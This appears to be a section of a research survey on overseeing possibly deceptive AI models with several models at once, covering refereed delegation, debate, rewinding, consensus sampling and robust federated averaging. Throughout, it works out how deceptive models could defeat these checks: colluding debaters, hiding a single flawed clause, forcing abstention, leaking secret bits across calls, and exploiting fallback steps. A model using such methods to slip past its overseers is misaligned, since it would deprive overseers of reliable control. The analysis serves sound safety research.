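One honest model is enough when the overseer can check its evidence, but many answers are too large to check in full. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a solution to a version of this problem for computer programs. A client with a weak computer hires several powerful servers to run the same program. The client is guaranteed to find the correct result if at least one server is honest, even without knowing beforehand which one. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave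 the method its name.

The method relies on a simple property of programs. If two servers start a program of, say, a million steps in the same state and finish in different states, they must have diverged at some particular step.

1. The client asks both servers for the state of the program after step 500,000.
2. If the two states match, the servers diverged in the second half. If they differ, the servers diverged in the first half.
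3. The client repeats the question for the midpoint of that half, and continues in the same way. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step.
4. The servers now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The client runs the step and sees which server got it wrong.

However a dishonest server lies, at least one of its lies will be exposed. Its final state is wrong, so somewhere between the shared start and that state it must claim a step that the program wouldn't take. To save time, the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of each state. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so once a server has sent a hash, it can't later substitute a different state.

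With five servers, the client keeps settling disputes until the remaining servers agree. Every dispute eliminates at least one dishonest server and never an honest one, so four disputes, or about 80 rounds, are enough. If all five are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result without knowing it.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. The referee finds the training step where two providers diverged, then narrows the disagreement to a single mathematical operation within that step and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

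The main obstacle was that honest providers can disagree. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small language model about 60% slower on one type of chip. They estimated the total overhead at less than a factor of ten, including running every job at least twice. Cryptographic proofs that need no honest provider require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

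Refereed delegation guarantees only that a provider ran a particular program correctly. If the program is a deceptive language model, the overseer learns that the answer came from that model, but not whether the answer is true. The guarantee can still help detect a company that secretly substitutes one model for another.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman come closer to that question. In their setting, a learner wants to know which of two models better predicts the results of expensive tests, such as laboratory experiments on a protein. In the simplest version of their method, the learner picks a sample of cases and asks two advisers for the models' predictions and the true results. If the advisers disagree, the learner checks one disputed value and from then on believes whichever adviser was right about it. A single experiment is enough to identify the liar because one adviser is assumed to be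 honest.

That single experiment also distinguishes the two worlds in the voting argument. With one honest model and one deceptive model, voting is useless, but a human query about a point on which they disagree settles which one to believe.

### Debate between AI models

Debate extends the same approach to questions that no fixed program answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, before a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

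Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show why a short debate can settle a large question. In their example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob says her count is wrong. Alice must split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

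Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. A judge who hears from only one model can solve the problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class.

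Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, taking turns to choose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

Refereed delegation assumes an honest server, whereas in debate the competition is supposed to produce honesty. Irving and colleagues say this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical question for any particular setting. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the overseer has to assume that the models have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful.

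Deceptive models may violate the last assumption. If both debaters are copies of one deceptive model, each may recognise that it would gain more by letting the other's lie pass than by winning the round. The overseer would see an apparently lively argument about minor points, but neither debater would be honest.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about this danger. Zhang and colleagues review several in which judges made more mistakes with a single AI adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. This is good evidence that an honest opponent helps. But the experimenters told the debaters to defend opposing answers, so one of them always argued for the truth.

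#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an honest debater can lose. In refereed delegation, the honest server has run the same program as the liar, so it can compare their states and find where they differ. An honest debater may have reached its conclusion through entirely different reasoning. It may be sure that the liar's conclusion is false but unable to identify which of the liar's many steps contains the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

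If the honest debater can't tell which half of an argument contains the flaw, it can guess. With a single flaw and 20 rounds of halving, it would guess right every time only about once in a million debates. It could instead say that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but a liar could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have no way to tell the honest debater from the liar.

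Irving and colleagues' theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which would let them find any flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the more realistic assumption that their computing power is limited. It treats the task as a computation that sometimes requires a person's judgment, and its protocols need only a few of those judgments to catch a false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different form of debate to avoid the problem of hidden flaws.

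The judge can also make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues study this case with a person who questions a single model. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly with a combined probability of 98% in each round, they can guarantee only about a 67% chance that a true claim survives 20 rounds. Debate by halving suffers less from this because the person judges only the last step, but a mistake there lets the liar win.

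### Rewinding a model that may be deceptive

If no model is known to be truthful, the overseer has no efficient general way to check a single model's work directly. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that no protocol can do this for every computation that relies on human judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the overseer has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments, ε, is wrong. A model can make the result wrong only by misreporting more than that share, so random spot checks will probably catch it. If ε is 5%, for example, 90 random checks miss the deception less than 1% of the time, whether the computation uses ten thousand judgments or ten million.

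Spot checks work only if the model has fixed its claims before it learns which ones the overseer will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) enforces this by returning the model to a saved state between questions, which is impossible with a human witness. The overseer tells the model to work out its full record of the computation, including every human judgment it claims to rely on, and then saves a snapshot of the model. The overseer asks about one item in the record, restores the snapshot, asks about another, and so on. Each time, the model answers with no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. The overseer uses some questions to check that the record is consistent and others to compare the claimed judgments with real ones.

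Guan and colleagues prove that even a model with unlimited computing power can pass off a wrong result at most one time in three, and that repeating the protocol makes this chance as small as the overseer likes. This holds even if no model is truthful. A deceptive model can still refuse to cooperate or give answers that fail the checks, so the overseer needs a cooperative model to get a right result.

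The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The overseer can restore the model's entire state, including any random numbers it uses. A company can do this with a model on its own machines, but a customer who reaches the model through an online service usually can't.
- The model has no outside memory that survives a rewind. An agent with internet access could leave itself a note.
- The task is a fully specified computation, with human judgments as the only outside input, and those judgments count as correct.
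- The result is robust to a small share of wrong judgments.
- The overseer can afford to process the description of the whole computation once in advance, although the result of that work serves for many inputs.

In their test, Guan and colleagues replaced the human judge with the same kind of digit classifier used in the debate experiment. Each computation ran the classifier on many partial views of an image and took a majority vote. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of times the overseer queried the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. For the largest computations, the model's side of the work took about 60 times as long as running the computation itself.

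These figures show that the protocol runs and that the number of checks stays small, but not that the protocol was needed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated a majority vote just as well by sampling a similar number of views without a model. They also chose images for which the result was robust, and ignored the overhead of saving and restoring the model.

Robustness is the assumption most likely to fail where deception matters. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company broke. If a single memo might prove a violation, a deceptive model would need to misreport only that memo. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. A deceptive model would need to hide only one bad clause in it.

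Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through repetition, for instance by asking several people the same question. That protects against careless people, but not against a model that misreports their judgments on one bad clause. Suppose ten people judge each of a contract's 1,000 passages. A model that misreports about half of the judgments on one passage has changed roughly 5 out of 10,000, or 0.05%. To catch that reliably by random checks, the overseer would need to check thousands of judgments, which is more work than having one person read every passage.

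An honest opponent makes this case easy because it can point to the clause, which the overseer can then confirm is bad with one human query. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman find a similar gap for a learner comparing two predictive models to high precision. The learner has to look up the truth only once if it has two advisers and one is honest, but for almost every possible input if it has a single adviser that may be dishonest.

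## Consensus sampling: combining models' output probabilities and abstaining when they differ

Counting matching answers fails for long outputs because honest models almost never write the same thing. Suppose a program can be written in two equally good ways at each of 50 points. It then has 2⁵⁰ good versions, about a quadrillion, and two honest models that choose at random will almost never produce the same one. But the models still agree on the probability of each version.

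Kalai and colleagues use this second kind of agreement in consensus sampling, the algorithm that implements their rule that the overseer releases only outputs that enough of the models could plausibly have written. A generative model assigns a probability to each possible output and draws one, so the overseer can calculate how likely each model was to write a text that another model wrote. For a language model, the software multiplies together the probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it.

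The probabilities have to be genuine, and Kalai and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't cover an adversary who can misrepresent them. A company that runs the models itself can read the probabilities from the software that draws the tokens, so a deceptive model can't misreport them. The model also can't hide a flawed program by giving it a low probability, because it would then rarely write that program. Customers of online services often see far fewer of the probabilities. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, worked with one service that returned only the five most likely next tokens and another that returned at most twenty.

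Consensus sampling is harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) deals with the same difficulty in image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps, by comparing whole sequences of steps instead of finished pictures. An overseer could likewise compare the reasoning and the answer together, but two models are less likely to agree on both than on the answer alone.

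### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes as input the number of models n (which Kalai and colleagues call k), the number s that the overseer assumes are safe, and the maximum number of rounds R. The overseer doesn't need to know which models are safe. Here, a model is safe if it is very unlikely to produce an unsafe output for the given prompt.

1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it write a candidate output.
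2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to the candidate, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n. The result lies between 0 and 1. Release the candidate with that probability.
4. If the candidate isn't released, discard it and start another round.
5. After R rounds without a release, abstain.

For example, an overseer might combine three models, A, B and C, with s = 2. If A writes a good program to which A, B and C give probabilities of 6, 4 and 0 quadrillionths, the two smallest probabilities average 2 quadrillionths and all three average 3.33. The overseer therefore releases the program with probability 2/3.33, or 0.6. If C is deceptive and writes a program with a hidden flaw, C might give it a probability of 9 quadrillionths while A and B each give it a millionth of that. The overseer would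 then release it with a probability of about 3 in a million.

The overseer never inspects either program for flaws. The second one fails only because A and B would almost never have written it.

### Why the risk stays low

In any round, the algorithm draws a given output with the average probability that the n models give it. Step 3 divides by that same average, so the two cancel. The chance of releasing the output in that round is therefore exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average probability that s safe models give it. Deceptive models can lower this chance, but they can't raise it above the safe models' average.

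Kalai and colleagues show that the result is the same as if the safe models wrote R drafts and the adversary chose one of them to release, or none. An unsafe output can get through only if at least one of the R drafts is unsafe. Therefore, for any prompt, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This safety theorem holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody can check, such as "contains a hidden message".

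The theorem's guarantee is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is of little use when that risk is substantial. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models with perhaps a 5% chance of being jailbroken, for which a guarantee of ten times that risk is useless. They intend the method for harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as a planted back door or a coded message. Consensus sampling will let an ordinary bug through if the safe models often make the same mistake.

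### When the algorithm abstains

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models' output probabilities overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If one model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and another gives each answer 50% of the time, the smaller probabilities are 0.5 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so the overlap is 0.8. Overlap ranges from 0 for models that never produce the same output to 1 for identical models.

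A deceptive model can reduce the chance of release by giving zero probability to everything the safe models might write. If there are f deceptive models and f is less than s, at least one of the s smallest probabilities comes from a safe model, so candidates that the safe models share can still be released. If f is s or more, the deceptive models can make all s of the smallest probabilities zero, and the algorithm then always abstains.

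The abstention theorem therefore requires s > n/2. It also requires overlap among n − s + 1 of the safe models, enough to outnumber the n − s hostile ones. If that overlap is Δ, the probability of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, and each safe model has a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe output. Then Δ/s is 0.1, and the abstention bound is 0.9 to the power R. At R = 4, the risk is at most 4 in a million, but the algorithm may abstain up to 66% of the time. At R = 20, the risk is at most 20 in a million and abstention falls to at most about 12%. Getting abstention below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 in a million.

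This is a good tradeoff, but it depends on how much the two safe models overlap. If they overlapped by only 0.001, the overseer would need about 4,200 rounds to reduce abstention to 12%, and the risk bound would rise to about 0.4%.

A lower s keeps the group safe against more deceptive models, but fewer of them are needed to force abstention. Choosing a voting threshold involves the same trade-off.

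### Relying on a single safe model

With s = 1, the overseer releases a candidate with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average probability across the models. One safe model is then enough for safety. If its risk is one in a million and R = 20, the group's risk is at most 20 in a million, even if every other model is deceptive and nobody knows which one is safe.

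However, a single deceptive model can force the algorithm to abstain on every prompt by answering with gibberish that no other model would write, because it then gives zero probability to every other response. As with a unanimous vote, a cleverer model would force abstention only on selected prompts.

A deceptive model can also steer the result without writing anything unusual. Suppose a safe model reviews an update to another AI system and mentions a problem in 95% of its drafts. A deceptive model could imitate the safe model's style but always leave the problem out. With s = 1 and R = 20, the overseer would receive a report that omits the problem about 64% of the time, and no report the rest of the time. The theorem allows this because its limit on the risk is 20 times the safe model's 5%, or 100%. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only for outputs that the safe model would almost never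 produce.

The s = 1 case closely resembles the copyright method of Vyas and colleagues. They split the training data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and generate outputs in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A passage that only one model has memorised then almost never appears. But neither of their models is adversarial, so they didn't have to handle a model that deliberately blocks outputs by assigning them very low probabilities.

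### Leakage and repeated use

If the adversary can only choose one of the R drafts or abstain, this also limits how much secret information a deceptive model can hide in the output. A choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 2.3 bits per call at R = 4 and 4.4 bits at R = 20. A deceptive model that writes a page of text on its own could hide much more.

These limits apply to each call separately, so they add up. If every call leaked the maximum at R = 20, 59 calls could leak a 256-bit encryption key. With a risk of 20 in a million per call, the bound on the expected number of unsafe outputs reaches one after 50,000 calls, which a busy coding assistant might make in a day.

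This accumulation can actually happen and isn't just an artefact of loose mathematics. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) examines the copyright guarantee that Vyas and colleagues proposed, which also limits, for each prompt, how much likelier an output is than under a safe model. Cohen proved that a model can satisfy this guarantee on every prompt and still let a user recover training data word for word, a few bits at a time, through a fixed sequence of prompts.

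For example, suppose each prompt asks for one bit of a secret. A safe model with no information about the secret gives the correct bit half the time. A leaking model that always gives the correct bit is only twice as likely as the safe model to be correct, which a factor-of-two guarantee permits. Over a thousand prompts, the leaking model reveals a thousand bits.

However, because the guarantee holds for every prompt, it works well against a deceptive model that behaves perfectly for months and then attacks on the most important question. Consensus sampling never relies on a model's record, so the earlier good behavior doesn't help the attack, and the risk on that question is still at most R times that of the safe models. The attacker would do better to spread the harm over many outputs that each look like something a safe model might write.

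### How much do real models overlap?

Kalai and colleagues call it a crucial limitation that even benign language models may overlap very little. They cite experiments in which Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate halves of a collection of web text and measured their overlap one token at a time. The figures correspond to a typical overlap of about 85% for models with 350 million parameters and about 70% for models with 125 million.

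An overlap of 85% per token, multiplied over 100 tokens, shrinks to about one in seven million. That figure is probably too low because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a good model tends to stick to a convention once a text has adopted it, so an early difference in style needn't reduce the overlap again at every later token. Vyas and colleagues didn't measure the overlap of whole texts. Their larger models also overlapped more than their smaller ones, so we can't infer the overlap of today's models from these results.

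Narang and colleagues tested the algorithm on complete outputs. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of medical advice and a task that asks for short, structured interpretations of users' requests. They trained some copies on good medical advice and others on bad advice. They then combined four copies at a time, with R = 20.

| Group of four copies | Assumed safe (s) | Structured outputs released | Medical answers released | Medical answers judged bad |
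|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bad, 3 good | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 bad, 2 good | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 bad, 1 good | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 bad, 3 good | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With s = 1, the algorithm released about 90% of the short outputs but almost none of the medical answers. This was partly due to the bad copies, because s = 1 requires all four copies to support an answer. When Narang and colleagues set s = 3 for the group with one bad copy, the algorithm released nearly everything. On its own, the bad copy gave bad advice about half the time.

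The s = 3 result shows that consensus sampling can work on free-form text with an honest majority. But the three good copies started from the same model and trained on the same data, differing only in the random numbers used in training. The output probabilities of models from different companies would presumably overlap much less. The safety theorem also gave only a weak guarantee. Because the good copies gave bad advice about 4% of the time by themselves, the theorem allowed a risk of up to 83%, though the algorithm did far better than that.

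In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin each answer with "Eagle" and another to begin with "Topaz". The algorithm abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each, because this harmless difference removed the overlap between otherwise similar models.

Kalai and colleagues ran two experiments, a synthetic 64-bit test and a test with 30 image prompts. A synthetic test can confirm that the algorithm behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it can't show whether real models overlap. The image test doesn't show this either, because both safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the theory predicts an abstention rate of about 0.5 to the power R, or 6% at R = 4.

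Thirty prompts are also too few to test a claim about rare harms. Even if none of 30 outputs is unsafe, the true rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence, and the method is meant for risks nearer to one in a million. Estimates of the abstention rate are imprecise too. A measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Ways to get more overlap

The simplest remedy, as with voting, is to ask for outputs that leave little room for variation. Kalai and colleagues mention yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. In tests by Narang and colleagues, structured outputs had a high release rate, which fits this suggestion.

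For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues propose having a small, weak model write them. Several large models would each give it a short hint, and it would write a version based on each one. Because one model writes every version, the versions should overlap more. A deceptive large model would have to get a hidden flaw through both a short hint and a small model that is unlikely to plant flaws itself. The drawback is that the output can be only as good as a weak model can produce with hints.

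The overseer can instead loosen the test by multiplying the release probability in step 3 by 2^L, capped at 1. This greatly reduces abstention, but it also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L, and each call can leak L more bits. Kalai and colleagues argue that the bound may be too pessimistic in practice, because an adversary that doesn't know the safe models' probabilities may have an output distribution that overlaps little with theirs.

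An image experiment by Vyas and colleagues gives this idea some support. They added many copies of two extra pictures to a set of small photographs, and a generator trained on the full set reproduced both pictures. They then rejected any output that this generator was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce as either of two models, each trained on half the data. This removed only 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy of the two pictures. The memorised images stood out so clearly that even this loose threshold caught them, and its exact value hardly mattered.

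Unlike a memorised picture, a deceptive language model can try to get past the test. It was probably trained on much of the same text as the safe models, so it may be able to predict quite well what they would write. It could then choose a flaw that they would also produce occasionally, and a loose test would let that through.

Narang and colleagues avoid abstention in their own method by combining the models' probabilities at every token instead of judging finished answers. One of their rules takes the lowest probability that any model gives to each possible next token, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. This always produces an answer, but the scaling weakens the guarantee a little at each step, and weakens it more when the models overlap less. At an overlap of 85% per token, the risk bound after 100 tokens is about seven million times the safest model's own risk.

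Another rule falls back on the original model wherever the fine-tuned copies depart from it in different directions. Even with three bad copies out of four, only 3 of 80 medical answers were bad, compared with 13 of 80 under the first rule. This is a sensible defence against bad fine-tuning data, but it would not protect against deception the original model had already learned, because every copy would inherit it and the fallback would restore it.

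### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling as an improvement on the original algorithm. This version also aims to always give an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the candidates that came closest to release and returns the one with the highest score. A candidate's score is the sum of the n − s largest probabilities that the models give it.

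The risk bound then gains a second term, (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round releases an output. This is the probability that all R rounds fail, in which case the final step returns an output whose risk the theorem doesn't limit. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible because Z is greater than zero and R can grow, but it is small only if R is large compared with 1/Z. With Z = 0.01 and R = 10, it is about 0.90, so about nine answers in ten come from the final step, which has no guarantee.

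More rounds would shrink the extra term, but slowly. With Z = 0.01, getting it below one in a million takes about 1,375 rounds, which also multiplies the safe models' risk by 1,375. Cui and colleagues state their guarantee for values of R up to the number of models, so with five models it covers at most five rounds. After five rounds, the extra term would be 0.59 even if Z were 0.1.

Deceptive models can also exploit the final step. Suppose there are five models, three of them safe, with s = 3 and R = 3. The safe models write long programs in such different styles that no candidate passes. The two deceptive models always write the same flawed program, so each gives it a probability of 1 and its score is 2. A safe model's program scores close to 0, because even the model that wrote it was very unlikely to produce exactly that version. The algorithm therefore returns the flawed program whenever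 it picks a deceptive model in any of the three rounds, which happens 78% of the time. Choosing one model at random would return the flawed program only 40% of the time, and ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

Cui and colleagues report that their method raised the "safe rate" about fivefold in simulations. They define the safe rate as the share of requests for which a safe model wrote the final output, so an abstention counts against the original algorithm as much as an output from an unsafe model. Separating the two gives a different picture:

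| Simulation | Method | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling released about twice as many outputs from unsafe models as the original algorithm did, but these made up a smaller share of all the outputs it released, especially when the unsafe models colluded. It may therefore suit an overseer who must act on every request. But the simulations recorded which model wrote each output, and an unsafe model can write a harmless one. The original algorithm releases an unsafe model's candidate only to the extent that other models might have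 written it too, so the figures don't measure how often either method would cause harm.

No other way of using the probabilities can avoid this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any method that never abstains, there is some choice of s safe models and an unsafe output for which the risk is at least 1/Z times the safe models' average. That multiple is 100 when Z is 0.01 and a million when Z is one in a million. They also prove that any method that abstains less often than consensus sampling has a higher worst-case multiple. An overseer who wants fewer abstentions at the same risk therefore needs models that overlap more, or information from outside the group, such as a person's answer whenever the algorithm abstains.

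## Robust averaging in federated learning: theorems and tests

When models answer in numbers, such as risk scores, the overseer can combine the answers directly, for instance by averaging them. Most of what researchers know about averaging numbers from partly hostile sources comes from federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) cites its use by Google to predict the next word on Android keyboards and by a group of pharmaceutical companies for drug discovery.

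Training proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant works out how to change the model so that it does better on that participant's own data, and sends the change back. This update is a vector, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters.
3. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule and applies the result to the model.

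The server is in the same position as a trusted overseer, since it receives every update directly. It normally averages the updates, perhaps giving more weight to participants with more data. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single hostile participant can make this average any value it likes. Suppose five participants each propose a change to one parameter, and the four honest ones propose 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4. The fifth can make the overall average −100 by sending −516. Unequal weights don't prevent this, because the hostile participant can adjust its update to compensate.

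### Four alternatives to the average

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the average. Four of them come up most often:

- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- The **geometric median** treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median.
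- **Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the updates. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score.

The table shows what each rule does with the five numbers when the hostile participant sends an extreme value and when it sends a moderate one. The honest participants' numbers average 4.

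| Rule | Fifth participant sends 104 | Fifth participant sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24 | 3.6 |
| Median (either kind) | 4 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | 3 |
| Krum | 3 | 2 |

All the robust rules handle the outlier, 104. Krum, for example, scores each value by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The value 3 has neighbours at 2 and 4, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2, while 104 scores over 19,000.

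The value 2 is harder to deal with because an honest participant sent the same number. It pulls the result of every rule below the honest average, and the plain average stays closest to it. But whatever the fifth participant sends, the median stays between 3 and 4 and the trimmed mean between 3 and 4.67.

Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two hostile participants can manipulate a simpler rule, in which the server picks the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose three honest participants send 2, 3 and 4, and one hostile participant sends 1,000. The second hostile participant sends 252.25, the average of all five values. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 252.25.

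Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the total number of participants and f is the number of hostile ones. Tolerating one hostile participant therefore requires at least five participants in total, and tolerating two requires at least seven. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly different version of Krum that tolerates any hostile minority.

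The original proof also requires the honest updates to be accurate. With five participants, one of them hostile, the typical error of an honest update must be less than about a quarter of the length of the true update. This condition gets harder to meet as the model approaches its best parameters, because the true update shrinks towards zero.

### How much error remains

The breakdown point of a rule is the share of hostile participants at which its error can grow without limit. No rule has a breakdown point above one half, for the same reason that voting requires an honest majority. Suppose two participants send values near 3 and three send values near 1,000. The right answer is about 3 if the three are hostile and about 1,000 if the other two are. Any output is wrong by at least roughly 500 in one of these cases, and the hostile group could have made the gap as large as it wanted.

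When a minority of f out of n participants is hostile, the error depends on how much the honest participants differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) divides the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates. The largest possible value of this ratio is the rule's robustness coefficient, κ. The paper shows that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

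An example with five participants shows why. Suppose four send 0 and one sends 1, and at most one is hostile. The server has to output 0, because the four zeros may be the honest values, and their variance is zero. But if one of the zeros is the hostile value instead, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The squared error is then 1/16, a third of the variance, which matches f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

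This minimum rises steeply as the share of hostile participants approaches one half. With 100 participants, it is 0.125 if 10 are hostile, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are.

Most rules do worse than the minimum. Krum relies on a single participant's update, so its error doesn't vanish even when hostile participants are very rare. Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived upper and lower limits on κ for both rules. For 100 participants with 10 hostile, their formulas put κ between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between about 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum averaging 90 updates. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better in the worst case, though it usually does better in experiments.

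Allouah and colleagues found that Krum and the two medians come within a constant factor of the minimum if the server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including the update itself.

Adding participants doesn't help if the share of hostile ones stays the same, because κ depends only on that share. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that giving each participant more data does help. For the trimmed mean, the error due to hostile participants is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data each participant has. This result assumes that everyone's data comes from the same source.

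### Honest participants who differ

People who type in different languages produce different data, and collecting more from each person does not remove the difference. An update that looks nothing like the others may come from a hostile participant or from the only one who writes in Welsh. The server should ignore the update in the first case and use it in the second, but it cannot distinguish the two cases from the update alone.

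*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that hostile participants can cause an error that more rounds of training can't remove. If a share δ of the participants are hostile and the honest participants' updates have a variance of ζ², every training method can end up with an error of at least the order of δζ².

The same paper also describes a new attack in which all the hostile participants copy one honest participant, so that the server gives that participant's data too much weight. Nobody sends anything unusual. In the paper's test, 5 of 25 participants did this while the group trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each honest participant held only some of the digits. Plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for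 Krum. When every honest participant had the same mix of digits, all four were above 90%.

The robust rules can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. In another test, which had none, some digits were much rarer than others. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the two medians and Krum reached only 80% to 90% because they treated updates about the rare digits as outliers.

Differences between honest participants can also lower the breakdown point. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) consider the realistic case in which honest participants disagree more when the model is further from its best parameters. They let the variance of the honest updates reach G² plus B² times the squared length of the average honest update. The breakdown point is then 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B is zero, one third if B² is 1 and one tenth if B² is 8. The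 proof again uses two scenarios with the same updates but different honest participants, and shows that the best models for the two scenarios can be arbitrarily far apart.

These limits don't always apply. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the leftover error disappears if the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once and the honest updates don't differ too much during training. At the best parameters, no change would improve the fit to any honest participant's data, so all the honest updates are close to zero and a hostile one stands out. They argue that such a fit is possible in most realistic settings. It is impossible if honest participants give different answers to the same question, because no single model can match them all.

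Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, drop the requirement that all participants share the whole model. Participants jointly train the part that turns raw data into useful features, and each keeps a personal final layer that turns those features into answers. Their bounds then no longer include the persistent error caused by differences among honest participants, and the remaining terms shrink with more data or more rounds.

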